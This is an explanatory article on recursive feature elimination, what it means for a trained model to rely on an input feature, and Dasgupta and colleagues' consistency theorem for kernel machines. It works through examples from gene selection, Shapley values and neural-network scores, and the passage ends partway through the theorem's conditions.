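# Recursive feature elimination and its consistency guarantees as a test of which inputs a trained model relies on, and where they fail for deep networks

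## What does it mean for a trained model to rely on an input feature?

Recursive feature elimination (RFE) is a method for deciding which inputs a prediction needs. It trains a model, removes the input that matters least, retrains on the rest, and repeats. For some classes of model, this process has been proven to end with the correct set of inputs as the amount of data grows. Whether RFE can also test what a trained model, such as a deep neural network, relies on depends first on what "relies on" means. The phrase has two meanings, which give opposite answers in some very simple cases.

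An input feature is one coordinate of what a model receives, such as a gene's expression level, a pixel or a token of text, and the label is the quantity that the model should predict. A loss function assigns a number to each error, such as the squared loss (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the model's output on the input x and y is the true label. A model's risk is its expected loss on new data, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the training sample. Nobody can compute the risk exactly because the distribution of new data is not exactly known, so training usually relies on empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of models. Regularisation adds a penalty on complexity, so that training can choose a simple model over a complicated one that fits slightly better.

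A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layers before it. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of adjustable weights, with one column for each input feature. If a column is all zeros, the value of its feature cannot affect the rest of the network.

Much of the interest in what models rely on comes from models that predict well for bad reasons. When several cues predict the label, deep networks trained by empirical risk minimisation tend to rely on the simple ones that are easy to fit, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Accuracy can then drop sharply in a new setting where the cue has changed or vanished, and many of the known cases come from medical imaging. Another concern is that a model may rely on protected attributes. US courts use proprietary models to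 estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, asked how far one of them, COMPAS, relies on race, sex or proxies for them. Without access to the model itself, they concluded that these are probably not the dominant factors in its score. Scientists often fit a model only to learn about the subject they are studying, such as which genes carry information about a patient's response to a drug.

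### Two definitions

The first meaning of "relies on" concerns one fixed model. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, call the i-th input of a network non-significant if and only if replacing the i-th component of x with any real number s leaves f(x) unchanged for every x in the domain. A model functionally depends on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one x. This definition does not involve labels or the distribution of the data. A model does not depend on a feature whose column of first-layer weights is zero, but a non-zero column does not establish dependence, because later layers may give no weight to the units that the column feeds.

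A claim that a model relies on a feature must specify which inputs it covers. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish between a model that ignores a feature everywhere, one that ignores it near a particular input, and one whose derivative with respect to the feature is zero at a single point. When they examined a small network's classifications of handwritten zeros, the derivatives with respect to the pixels nearly vanished on the images the network classified most confidently, because its final layer was saturated there. These small derivatives don't show that the network ignores the pixels.

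The second meaning concerns the prediction problem. Withhold a feature, keep all the others available, and compare the lowest achievable risk before and after:

relevance of feature j = (lowest risk without j) − (lowest risk with all features).

The feature has predictive relevance if this difference is positive. The formula does not involve any particular trained model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call this difference conditional importance when the minimum is taken over all possible prediction rules.

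Whether a feature is relevant can change if the minimum runs over a narrower class. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which x1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and x2 and the label both equal the square of x1. With both features available, a linear rule predicts perfectly by copying x2. Without x2, the best linear rule is the constant 1/3, because x1 is uncorrelated with its square, and the squared-error risk rises from 0 to 4/45, or about 0.09. So x2 is relevant for linear rules but irrelevant for a class that includes quadratic rules, which can compute the square from x1. Relevance also depends on the loss. A feature that affects only the label's spread, and never its mean, is irrelevant under squared loss, though it would help in predicting the label's whole distribution.

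In practice the lowest achievable risk is unknown, so people train one model with the feature and one without it, and compare their losses on fresh data. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, contrast it with permutation importance, which trains a single model, shuffles one feature's values across the test examples, and records how much worse the model does. Fisher and colleagues call the retraining measure "algorithm reliance" and point out that it depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

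A retraining procedure therefore measures a feature's relevance relative to a model class and a training method, including the sample size, penalty and optimiser. How much this differs from the feature's relevance in the population depends on how good the training is. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) ran simulations in which one feature had a population importance of about 0.071, and found that its importance for a fitted learner can differ materially from that figure when the learner approximates the true conditional mean badly.

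### A copied feature

Suppose x1 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the label equals x1. Training produces the model f(x) = x1, which has zero risk.

At the input (1, 1), f outputs 1. Changing x1 alone to −1 changes the output to −1, so f functionally depends on x1. Changing x2 alone does not change the output at this input or any other, so f does not depend on x2. Retraining without x1 gives the model g(x) = x2, which also has zero risk. Retraining without x2 leaves the risk at zero too. The risk increases only when both inputs are withheld, because the best remaining prediction is the constant 0, which has a risk of 1.

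| Question | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does f(x) = x1 functionally depend on it? | Yes | No |
| Rise in the risk of f when its values are shuffled | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in the lowest achievable risk when it is withheld | 0 | 0 |

The table's rows are all correct and consistent, because the first two describe f and the last describes the problem that f solves. If training had produced x2 or the average (x1 + x2)/2 instead, the first two rows would have changed and the last would have stayed the same. All three models make identical predictions on every input that the distribution can produce. They differ only on inputs that never occur, such as (1, −1), where the average gives 0.

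Functional dependence on x1 can matter even if it appears only on inputs that never occur in the data, because a fixed model computes the same function when circumstances change. If the sensor behind x1 breaks after deployment, f fails and g does not, though no data from the original distribution could have distinguished them. The objection that such dependence is a fiction still has some force. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define a "structural" importance for the population that deliberately ignores input combinations that cannot occur, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) similarly faults shuffling because it tests a model on combinations unlike its training data.

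The disagreement grows gradually with the correlation between features, and exact copies are the extreme case. Dinh and Ho rule out perfectly correlated inputs, including exact copies, by assuming that the inputs have a positive density throughout an open region. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and let the label and the model f both equal x1, as before. Shuffling x1 raises the risk of f by 2 whatever the correlation. Withholding x1 raises the lowest achievable risk by 1 − ρ², which is 1 when the features are independent, 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.02 at 0.99. With a finite sample and an imperfect learner, a rise of 0.02 may be hard to tell from noise, even though f uses only x1.

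A feature can also be relevant to the label without the model relying on it, so finding that a feature would help predict the label does not prove that a given network uses it. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the label be x1 + x2, and suppose that poor training has again produced f(x) = x1. Then x2 is highly relevant, because withholding it raises the lowest achievable risk from 0 to 1, but f ignores it.

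In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) examined something close to both questions using about 93,000 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. In one experiment they blacked out a box around the lungs and trained new networks on what remained. These networks reached an AUC of 0.74 on pneumonia (AUC measures how well a model separates positive from negative cases; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.60 for a baseline that had only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection of the image. So the rest of the picture carries a good deal of information about the label, but this doesn't show whether a network trained on whole images uses it. To examine that, they took networks trained on whole images and tested them, without retraining, on altered ones. On all five conditions in the study, the networks did better on images without lungs than on images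 showing only the lungs. Only this second result bears on functional dependence, and it is somewhat uncertain evidence because a blacked-out X-ray looks like nothing in the training set. Not every cue outside the lungs is spurious, since an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, is visible there.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same choice in a dispute over Shapley values. Shapley values divide a model's output on one example among the features. Each feature's share is the change in expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The dispute was about how to assign values to the features that are still unknown. The interventional version draws these values without regard to the known features, while the observational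 version draws values that are plausible given the known ones.

In the copied-feature example, at the input (1, 1), the interventional version gives x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of 0, which matches what f computes. The observational version gives each feature 1/2, because learning either one reveals the other. Chen and colleagues show the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Observational values gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features the model uses, while interventional values gave it none.

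Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the application, whereas earlier writers had treated one or the other as a mistake. They support this with two experiments, one favoring each version. In the first, a model predicts whether a borrower will default, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. They reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order given by each version's ranking, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Changing a feature that the bank's model doesn't use does not help the applicant, however well that feature correlates with default, so in this case the explanation should be true to the model.

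The law on automated decisions also requires explanations to reflect what the system actually did. The US consumer finance regulator's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022) quoted an official interpretation that a lender's stated reasons "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". In a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A list of features that predict default in general would meet neither standard.

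The second experiment used gene expression data from leukaemia patients and an invented drug response, the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and so tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. A biologist choosing genes for follow-up wants the explanation to be true to the data and doesn't care which member of a correlated group the Lasso happened to keep. Part of the gap came from the choice of model. When they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated features, interventional values recovered more of the true genes, and in a tiny fraction of the computing time.

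Being true to the data is still not quite the same as measuring predictive relevance. Observational Shapley values split the credit for shared information, so each copy gets 1/2. The withholding test credits a feature only for information that the other features lack, so each copy gets 0. The split may well be more useful to the biologist, since a gene with zero relevance could still be the one that drives the response. Neither method shows which copy a particular model uses.

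RFE tests predictive relevance, because it retrains the model after each removal and the remaining features can take over from the one removed. In *Feature Elimination in Kernel Machines in Moderately High Dimensions*, Dasgupta, Goldberg and Kosorok (2013) also define the features to remove in terms of risk, as the largest set whose removal leaves the lowest risk in the model class unchanged. RFE removes features one at a time, so it does not remove both copies. Once one is gone, removing the other would raise the risk from 0 to 1, and the procedure should stop. But the risk is the same whichever copy remains, so RFE may discard x1 and keep x2. The label can still be predicted from x2, even though f relies on x1 and not x2.

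## How does recursive feature elimination work?

RFE began as a way to choose genes. By 2000, DNA microarrays could measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, but a typical study covered only a few dozen patients. With so many more genes than patients, it is easy to find a rule that classifies every patient in the study correctly but fails on new ones. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (2002), Guyon, Weston and colleagues wanted a small set of genes that could still classify patients well, because a diagnostic test on a few genes costs less and its genes are easier to verify.

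Guyon and colleagues could not try every subset of several thousand genes. The baseline method scored each gene separately, dividing the difference between its averages in the two classes by the sum of its standard deviations. This tends to rank genes that carry the same information at the top, and it misses genes that help only in combination. They instead trained one classifier on all the genes together and used its weights to rank them.

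### The squared weight as a score

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an input x by the sign of D(x) = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. When a flat boundary can separate the two classes, the SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. It does so by minimising

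J = ½‖w‖², subject to yₖ(w·xₖ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example xₖ with label yₖ = ±1.

The margin is 1/‖w‖, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. A variant called the soft margin allows violations at a price, for classes that overlap. RFE wraps this training in a loop:

1. Train the SVM on the surviving features.
2. Score each feature i by its squared weight, wᵢ².
3. Remove the feature with the lowest score and return to step 1.

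The later a feature is removed, the higher it ranks. Guyon and colleagues first rescaled each gene's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because otherwise changing the units would change the weights.

The ideal score would be the rise in J after removing the feature and retraining. With 2,000 genes, that would take about two million retrainings over the whole loop. Guyon and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a method for deleting weights from neural networks. Suppose training has minimised an objective E over weights uᵢ. For small changes δuᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives

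δE ≈ Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ (the last sum over i ≠ j),

where the g's are first derivatives of E and the h's are second derivatives. The first sum vanishes because the first derivatives are zero at a minimum. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone. Deleting weight i means δuᵢ = −uᵢ, so the estimated rise is ½hᵢᵢuᵢ². For J = ½‖w‖² every hᵢᵢ equals 1, and the estimate becomes ½wᵢ², which ranks features in the same order as wᵢ².

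The argument is a little loose for an SVM, because the constraints keep w away from the point where the derivatives of ½‖w‖² vanish. Guyon and colleagues also give a derivation that avoids this problem. An SVM's weight vector is a sum over training examples, w = Σ αₖyₖxₖ, and training can also choose the coefficients αₖ to maximise Σαₖ − ½‖w‖², under constraints that do not involve the features. The maximum equals the minimum of J. If the coefficients stay fixed, deleting feature i raises this expression by exactly ½wᵢ². Retraining them can only raise it further, so ½wᵢ² is a lower bound on the true rise in J, which may be much larger. Dasgupta and colleagues' version of the method, risk-RFE, instead scores features by the rise in regularised empirical risk.

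A score for single deletions is a poor guide to the effect of deleting many features at once. Le Cun and colleagues tested their estimate on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted rise in the objective matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions, then diverged from it, partly because the estimate ignores cross terms that matter more as deletions accumulate. Their procedure already alternated deletion with retraining. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage and magnitude-based methods often remove the wrong weights. RFE keeps the crude score but recomputes it after each removal to compensate.

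### A run by hand

Take four training examples with three features, where x2 is an exact copy of x1. Every feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Label | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1 |

The sign of x1 classifies all four examples correctly. x3 alone is useless because each of its values occurs once in each class, but combining it with x1 widens the margin.

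The SVM trained on all three features has weights 0.625, 0.625 and 0.75, with b = 0. For the first example, D(x) = 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, so it lies exactly on the margin, as do the other three examples.

| Round | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.56 | x2 (tied with x1) |
| 2 | 1.56 | – | 0.56 | x3 |
| 3 | 25 | – | – | – |

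In the first round, the two copies, x1 and x2, split a total weight of 1.25 equally. The score is the square of the weight, so each copy scores a quarter of what a single copy would. Once x2 is removed, x1 has the full weight and its score quadruples, while the score of x3 does not change. The last feature left is therefore x1. Training once and keeping only the top-scoring feature would have selected x3, but a classifier that uses x3 alone does no better than guessing.

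Even in this example, where the scores lead to the right removals, they are poor estimates of how much J increases. Removing x2 raises J by 0.39, from 0.67 to 1.06, which is about twice the estimate of 0.20. Removing x3 then raises it by 11.4, to 12.5, which is about forty times the estimate of 0.28, because the margin shrinks from 0.69 to 0.2.

The SVM from the first round has non-zero weights on all three features, so it uses all of them, but RFE keeps only x1. Here too, the surviving features differ from those the original model relies on.

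RFE can keep features that are useless individually, because each round trains on all the surviving features together. Guyon and colleagues tested this with a nonlinear SVM on a problem where the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, so neither feature predicts the label alone. They added 50 noise features. The method picked the right two features in 22 of 30 random trials with 30 training examples, and in 28 of 30 with 40 examples. With 100 examples, the test error was 3.5% using the two selected features and 44% using all 52.

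### The gene results and their correction

Guyon and colleagues used two public datasets. One had measurements of 7,129 genes in each of 72 samples from patients with one of two types of leukaemia. The other had measurements of 2,000 genes in each of 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They often measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all the samples but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every sample.

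According to the paper's abstract, two genes chosen by RFE gave zero leave-one-out errors on the leukaemia data, while the baseline ranking needed 64 genes to reach its best result of one error. On the colon data, four genes chosen by RFE gave 98% accuracy, against 86% for the baseline.

In both cases, however, RFE had chosen the genes using all the samples, including those that the leave-one-out test later set aside. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how much this biases the test. Among thousands of genes, some will match the labels of a few dozen patients by luck. If the selection step uses a patient's label, it favours genes that happen to fit that patient, and setting the patient aside afterwards does not undo this.

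They repeated the SVM procedure on 50 random splits of each dataset, selecting genes on one part and testing on the other. On the colon data, the lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. On the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate, the bias was about 5 percentage points. When they used all the samples for training, they estimated the bias at 10 to 15 points for colon and 2 to 3 for leukaemia.

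They also shuffled the class labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could carry real information about them, and ran RFE on 20 such datasets. The uncorrected leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what one would expect from random labels. An uncorrected accuracy of 90% on eight selected genes is therefore no evidence that any of them is relevant.

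The correct protocol puts the whole selection procedure inside the cross-validation:

1. Divide the samples into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run RFE from the full set of features on the other nine parts.
3. Train the classifier on the selected features and count its errors on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the ten parts and average the error rates.

Any use of the data to choose how many features to keep also belongs in step 2. Ambroise and McLachlan preferred ten-fold cross-validation to leave-one-out because its estimate varies less. They also recommended a form of the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement.

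Guyon and colleagues also reported more credible results on held-out samples. With 8 or 16 genes selected on 38 leukaemia samples, the SVM made no errors on the other 34, compared with five errors when it used every gene. On the colon data, with half the samples held out, its best result was three errors in 31, using eight genes. These figures are still slightly too favourable, because they come from the subset sizes that did best on the test samples. Guyon and colleagues also warned that leave-one-out error can be misleading. An exhaustive search among genes preselected by RFE easily found a pair with zero leave-one-out error on the leukaemia training samples, but this pair misclassified 13 of the 34 test samples.

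After the correction, RFE hardly improved the SVM's predictions, but it did show that most of the genes were unnecessary for them. Ambroise and McLachlan found that the SVM's error stayed roughly constant as RFE removed genes, until about 64 remained, and then rose sharply.

A gene can also predict the label for an uninteresting reason. Tumour samples tend to contain more epithelial cells and normal colon samples more muscle, so a gene that is active in smooth muscle separates the classes even if it has nothing to do with cancer. With 31 training samples, both RFE and the baseline ranked such a gene first. With all 62 samples, the first smooth-muscle gene came 41st in the SVM's ranking and 5th in the baseline's. Guyon and colleagues attributed the SVM's better result to its reliance on borderline samples, because RFE with two other linear classifiers still ranked a muscle gene 4th and 1st.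 They tested this explanation on only one dataset. RFE has no general way to distinguish such cues from the ones a scientist cares about, since both lower the risk.

Corrected cross-validation also doesn't verify the list of genes, because it estimates the error of the whole procedure. Ambroise and McLachlan note that each fold will generally select a set that shares only a few genes with the original one. *Stability* is a separate property, the degree to which the selected set stays the same when the sample changes. *A Comparative Analysis of Biomarker Selection Techniques* measured it on colon, leukaemia and prostate data by drawing 20 reduced datasets from each and comparing the selected genes. SVM-RFE was the least stable of the multivariate methods compared. One likely reason is that correlated genes can replace one another.

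### Removing features in blocks, and when to stop

Removing one feature at a time requires training the model once per feature. Guyon and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for the colon data and three hours for the leukaemia data on a Pentium processor. In many of their leukaemia experiments, they instead cut the 7,129 genes to 4,096 and then halved the number in each round, which reduces the number of trainings from 7,129 to 14.

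Removing features in large blocks has the same weakness as one-shot ranking. In the example above, removing the two lowest-scoring features in the first round would discard both x1 and x2 and leave the useless x3. Guyon and colleagues found that removing genes one at a time gave better results than removing them in blocks, but that the difference was significant only for subsets of fewer than about 100 genes. They suggested removing blocks at first, then single features once a few hundred remain.

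Later variants adjust how many features they remove at each step. *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias for the predictive classification* describes one that removes uninteresting genes in large chunks at first and in smaller ones later. It ran about 100 times faster than ordinary RFE with no loss of accuracy, even with the selection inside an outer resampling loop. In *Improving the Performance of SVM-RFE to Select Genes in Microarray Data*, Ding and Wilkins (2006) chose their chunks using ideas from simulated annealing, a randomised search method, and obtained nearly the same genes as the one-at-a-time procedure.

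RFE ranks every feature but does not determine how many to keep. Guyon and colleagues found leave-one-out error of little use for choosing that number because it was zero for many subsets. They tried other criteria, including the number of support vectors (the training examples that determine the boundary), but did not solve the problem. The subsets RFE produces are also nested, so the pair it selects must contain its top-ranked feature, even though the best pair overall may not.

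### Scores for neural networks

A neural network has no single weight per feature to square, so RFE needs a different score. Two common choices are the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the feature, and how much the network's performance drops when the feature's values are shuffled. Both take little compute because they use the network already trained in the current round.

*Radiomic Feature Selection Using Gradient Loss of Deep Neural Network* (Shakir, Mohatram and colleagues, 2026) used derivatives to select features for a network that separates early from advanced lung cancer. The researchers started with 106 measurements of tumour shape, intensity and texture, taken from the CT scans of 422 patients. For each feature xᵢ, they calculated the absolute derivative of the loss, |∂L/∂xᵢ|, and averaged it over the samples. They removed the features with the lowest averages, retrained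 the network, and repeated the process until 15 features were left. A larger network trained on those 15 reached 90.22% accuracy, compared with 88.30% for conventional RFE and 87.10% for a network with all 106 features.

The test set had 92 patients, so the lead over conventional RFE is about two patients. It is unclear whether the selection was independent of the test set. The text puts selection inside each cross-validation fold, but the step-by-step protocol selects the 15 features before splitting the data. If the code follows the protocol, the 90.22% has the bias that Ambroise and McLachlan described in 2002. The derivative-based score also has a weakness like the one that Raskutti and colleagues found with handwritten zeros. The derivatives nearly vanish on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so the average mostly reflects the examples that it gets wrong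 or is unsure about.

In *Hybrid physics-data-driven modeling for sea ice thermodynamics and transfer learning*, De Cillis, Carrassi and colleagues (2026) made 30 versions of a sea-ice model, each with wrong settings for the properties of snow. For each version, they trained small networks to predict its 60-day forecast error from 17 variables. They then ran RFE on each version's network for ice-volume error, scoring each variable by how much shuffling its values in the validation data worsened the predictions.

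The order of removal differed between versions of the model, so they compared the distribution of each variable's rank across all 30 versions. The validation loss began to rise consistently only after six or seven variables had been removed, mostly atmospheric ones such as rainfall and air temperature. They concluded that about ten variables would perform as well as the full set. The scores and the loss curve came from the same validation data, so the curve is probably somewhat optimistic, though choosing among 17 variables leaves much less room for luck than choosing among 2,000 genes.

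In their ranking, snow volume did not reach the most important group, even though wrong snow settings had caused all the errors. A variable's rank therefore need not match its causal role. Removing variables also made little difference to a network's loss when the network had learned little about the forecast error, so a flat loss curve can mean either that the variables are irrelevant or that the network was poorly trained.

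Shuffling scores have a known problem with correlated features. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derived how correlation changes these scores in one type of regression model. It also found in simulations that RFE, which recomputes the scores after each removal, performs well with correlated features. *Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar* (2026) followed a shuffling analysis of radar signals from walls with RFE, because a single ranking does not account for interactions or redundancy.

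Retraining after every removal becomes impractical for very large networks. At Pinterest, retraining a recommendation model typically takes days, so *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shuffles feature values in the existing model, groups the weakest features into candidate sets, and shuffles each set jointly. It retrains only once for each set that passes. This method removes features in blocks in a single round, so it is not strictly RFE.

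Their measurements show that the sum of individual scores can be a poor estimate of the effect of shuffling features together. They took 189 groups of features that had not reduced a ranking model's AUC when shuffled individually, and shuffled them cumulatively, starting with the least important. Of the 176 additions that changed the AUC, 68 lowered it. The individual scores added up to a 6.6% improvement in AUC, but shuffling all the groups together improved it by only 3.1%. The sum is inaccurate because it leaves out interactions between features, just as Le Cun and colleagues' estimate left out the cross terms.

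Arun and colleagues retrained a 111-feature search model three times, leaving out 32, 48 or 59 features. All three versions looked as good as the original on stored data. In a live test with users, the version without 59 features worsened a secondary metric, and Pinterest launched the version without 48.

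## When does recursive elimination provably find the correct features?

For its first ten years, RFE was supported by heuristic arguments and good results, but nobody had shown that it would end with the right features, even with unlimited data. In *Feature Elimination in Empirical Risk Minimization and Support Vector Machines*, Dasgupta, Goldberg and Kosorok (2013) changed RFE's score so that they could prove it would. The version published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2019 covers kernel machines, a family of models that includes the SVM. They proved selection consistency, meaning that the probability of selecting exactly the correct set of features tends to one as the sample grows.

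### Kernel machines

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The linear kernel is the dot product x·x′. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, quickly if the width γ is small. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x).

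Training chooses the coefficients α, and a classifier uses the sign of f(x). *Discovering feature relevancy and dependency by kernel-guided probabilistic model-building evolution* explains that this is equivalent to a linear classifier in a higher-dimensional space into which the kernel maps the inputs. The boundary can therefore curve, and the computation is still about as simple as for a flat one.

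The kernel's function space H, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, consists of all such sums, with any points allowed in place of the training inputs, and their limits. Every function in H has a norm ‖f‖, and for a finite sum, ‖f‖² = Σ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). With the linear kernel, f(x) = w·x and the norm is the length of w. With the Gaussian kernel, a function that bends sharply to match every training label tends to have a large norm. If the kernel never exceeds 1, then |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every x, so the norm limits how large the predictions can be.

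Training minimises the regularised empirical risk,

λ‖f‖² + (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L is the loss and λ sets the price of complexity. The soft-margin SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero for examples on the correct side of the margin and rises in a straight line for the others.

### Replacing the norm criterion

Guyon and colleagues scored a feature by how much its removal changes ‖f‖², which for a linear SVM is the squared weight. Aksu, Miller and Kesidis, in *Margin-Based Feature Selection Techniques for Support Vector Machine Classification*, identified two problems with this score. One arises even for linear SVMs. If feature m is deleted from a trained boundary without retraining, the margin becomes the smallest value, over the training examples, of

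(yₙf(xₙ) − yₙxₙₘwₘ) / √(‖w‖² − wₘ²).

A feature's squared weight determines only the denominator of the margin. The numerator also depends on each example's value for the feature, so removing a feature with a modest weight may move a borderline example to the wrong side of the boundary. Aksu and colleagues compared RFE with a method that chooses each removal by the resulting margin. On a dataset of national flags, with 68 features and ten training examples per class, their method kept larger margins and had better test accuracy overall, averaged over 21 trials.

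The other problem arises with the Gaussian kernel. Removing a feature never increases the distance between two inputs, so every kernel value rises or stays the same. In the sum for ‖f‖², pairs of examples with the same label count positively and pairs with opposite labels count negatively, so the norm may rise or fall. The original rule picks the feature whose removal reduces the norm least, which makes sense only if every removal reduces it. When the norm can rise, the "smallest reduction" may be a large increase. Aksu and colleagues found that with the Gaussian kernel, the norm does not always fall and RFE can give poor results.

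Another reason Dasgupta and colleagues changed the score is that λ has to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and the norm alone does not converge to anything that measures prediction error. Under suitable conditions, the whole objective (penalty plus empirical risk) converges to the lowest risk achievable with the remaining features, which is the quantity that defines predictive relevance. A score based on the whole objective also works for empirical risk minimisation without a penalty, where there may be no norm to compare.

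### The algorithm

To compare machines with different features, risk-RFE needs a restricted function space for each set J of removed features. Dasgupta and colleagues keep the input at its full length and set the coordinates in J to zero, so the restricted space Hᴶ contains every function that zeroes these coordinates and then applies some function from H. This works even for kernels that have no obvious version for shorter inputs. For example, k(x, x′) = xᵀAx′ with a fixed 2 × 2 matrix A is defined only for inputs with two coordinates. For Gaussian and dot-product kernels, zeroing the coordinates gives the same result as deleting them.

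Because the machine is retrained on the zeroed inputs, the zero is a constant that carries no information. It is not a guess at the missing value, as it would be if someone zeroed an input of a model that had already been trained. The loop is:

1. Start with J empty and train the machine on all the features.
2. For each surviving feature i, retrain with both J and i set to zero, and record the rise in the regularised empirical risk.
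3. Find the feature with the smallest rise. If that rise is at most a threshold δₙ, add the feature to J and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The score is thus the true rise in the objective after retraining, which Guyon and colleagues had only approximated to save time.

Dasgupta and colleagues state that their results also hold when the loop removes features in blocks. But the block sizes would have to adapt, because a loop that always removes two features cannot stop at the correct set if the number of irrelevant features is odd.

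### The theorem

Write R(J) for the lowest risk achievable in Hᴶ, and J* for the set of features that ought to go. Suppose that the conditions described below hold, and that the threshold δₙ shrinks to zero no faster than about n^(−β/(2β+1)), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the problem. Then, as n grows:

1. The probability that risk-RFE removes exactly J* tends to 1.
2. The risk of the final machine tends to the lowest risk in the original space H.

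Neither part describes the original machine, trained on all the features. If that machine uses a Gaussian kernel, it compares inputs on every coordinate, so at any finite sample size its output generally changes with the irrelevant features too.

The theorem places two conditions on the learning method, both standard in SVM theory. The loss must be convex, and its slope must be bounded whenever the predictions are bounded. Convexity matters because the theorem is about the function that exactly minimises the objective, which ordinary solvers can find when the loss is convex. The number of misclassified examples is not a convex loss, so the theorem's "correct features" for an SVM are those that matter for the hinge loss.

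The function space H must not be too complex. Choose 2^(i−1) representatives of the functions in H with norm at most 1, so that no function is far from its nearest representative. The i-th entropy number is the smallest distance for which this is possible. The theorem requires this number to be at most a·i^(−1/(2p)) on average, for some constants a ≥ 1 and 0 < p < 1. With p = 1/2, roughly squaring the number of representatives halves the allowed distance. This condition ensures that the average loss on the sample is close to the risk for all functions in a ball at once, including whichever one training chooses.

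The penalty λ must shrink to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that nλ tends to infinity. A fixed λ would distort the fit however much data arrived, but a smaller λ lets training search a larger set of functions. After rescaling the loss, the zero function has an objective of at most 1, so the minimiser's objective is also at most 1 and its norm is at most 1/√λ. If λ shrank as fast as 1/n, the set of functions within this bound would grow too quickly for us to tell from the sample which functions predict well and which fit it only by chance.

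The theorem's last condition on learning is that the approximation error A(λ) is at most cλ^β for some constant c. A(λ) is the amount by which the penalty raises the lowest achievable objective above the lowest risk. If H contains a function f* with the lowest risk, then A(λ) ≤ λ‖f*‖², so β = 1. With a smaller β, getting closer to the lowest risk requires functions with larger and larger norms. This assumption determines how fast the threshold may shrink, but consistency does not require it. When β = 1, the best λ shrinks like n^(−1/3), and the threshold may then shrink at about the same rate. Ignoring constants, the threshold would be 0.1 with a thousand examples and 0.01 with a million. For empirical risk minimisation over a bounded, compact class with no penalty, the threshold may shrink like n^(−1/2).

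### A path and a gap

The features must also meet three less routine conditions. Removing all of J* must leave the lowest risk unchanged. There must be a path to J*, meaning an order in which its features can be removed one at a time without changing the lowest risk at any step. Finally, removing any set that is not on such a path must raise the lowest risk by at least ε₀ > 0, called the risk gap.

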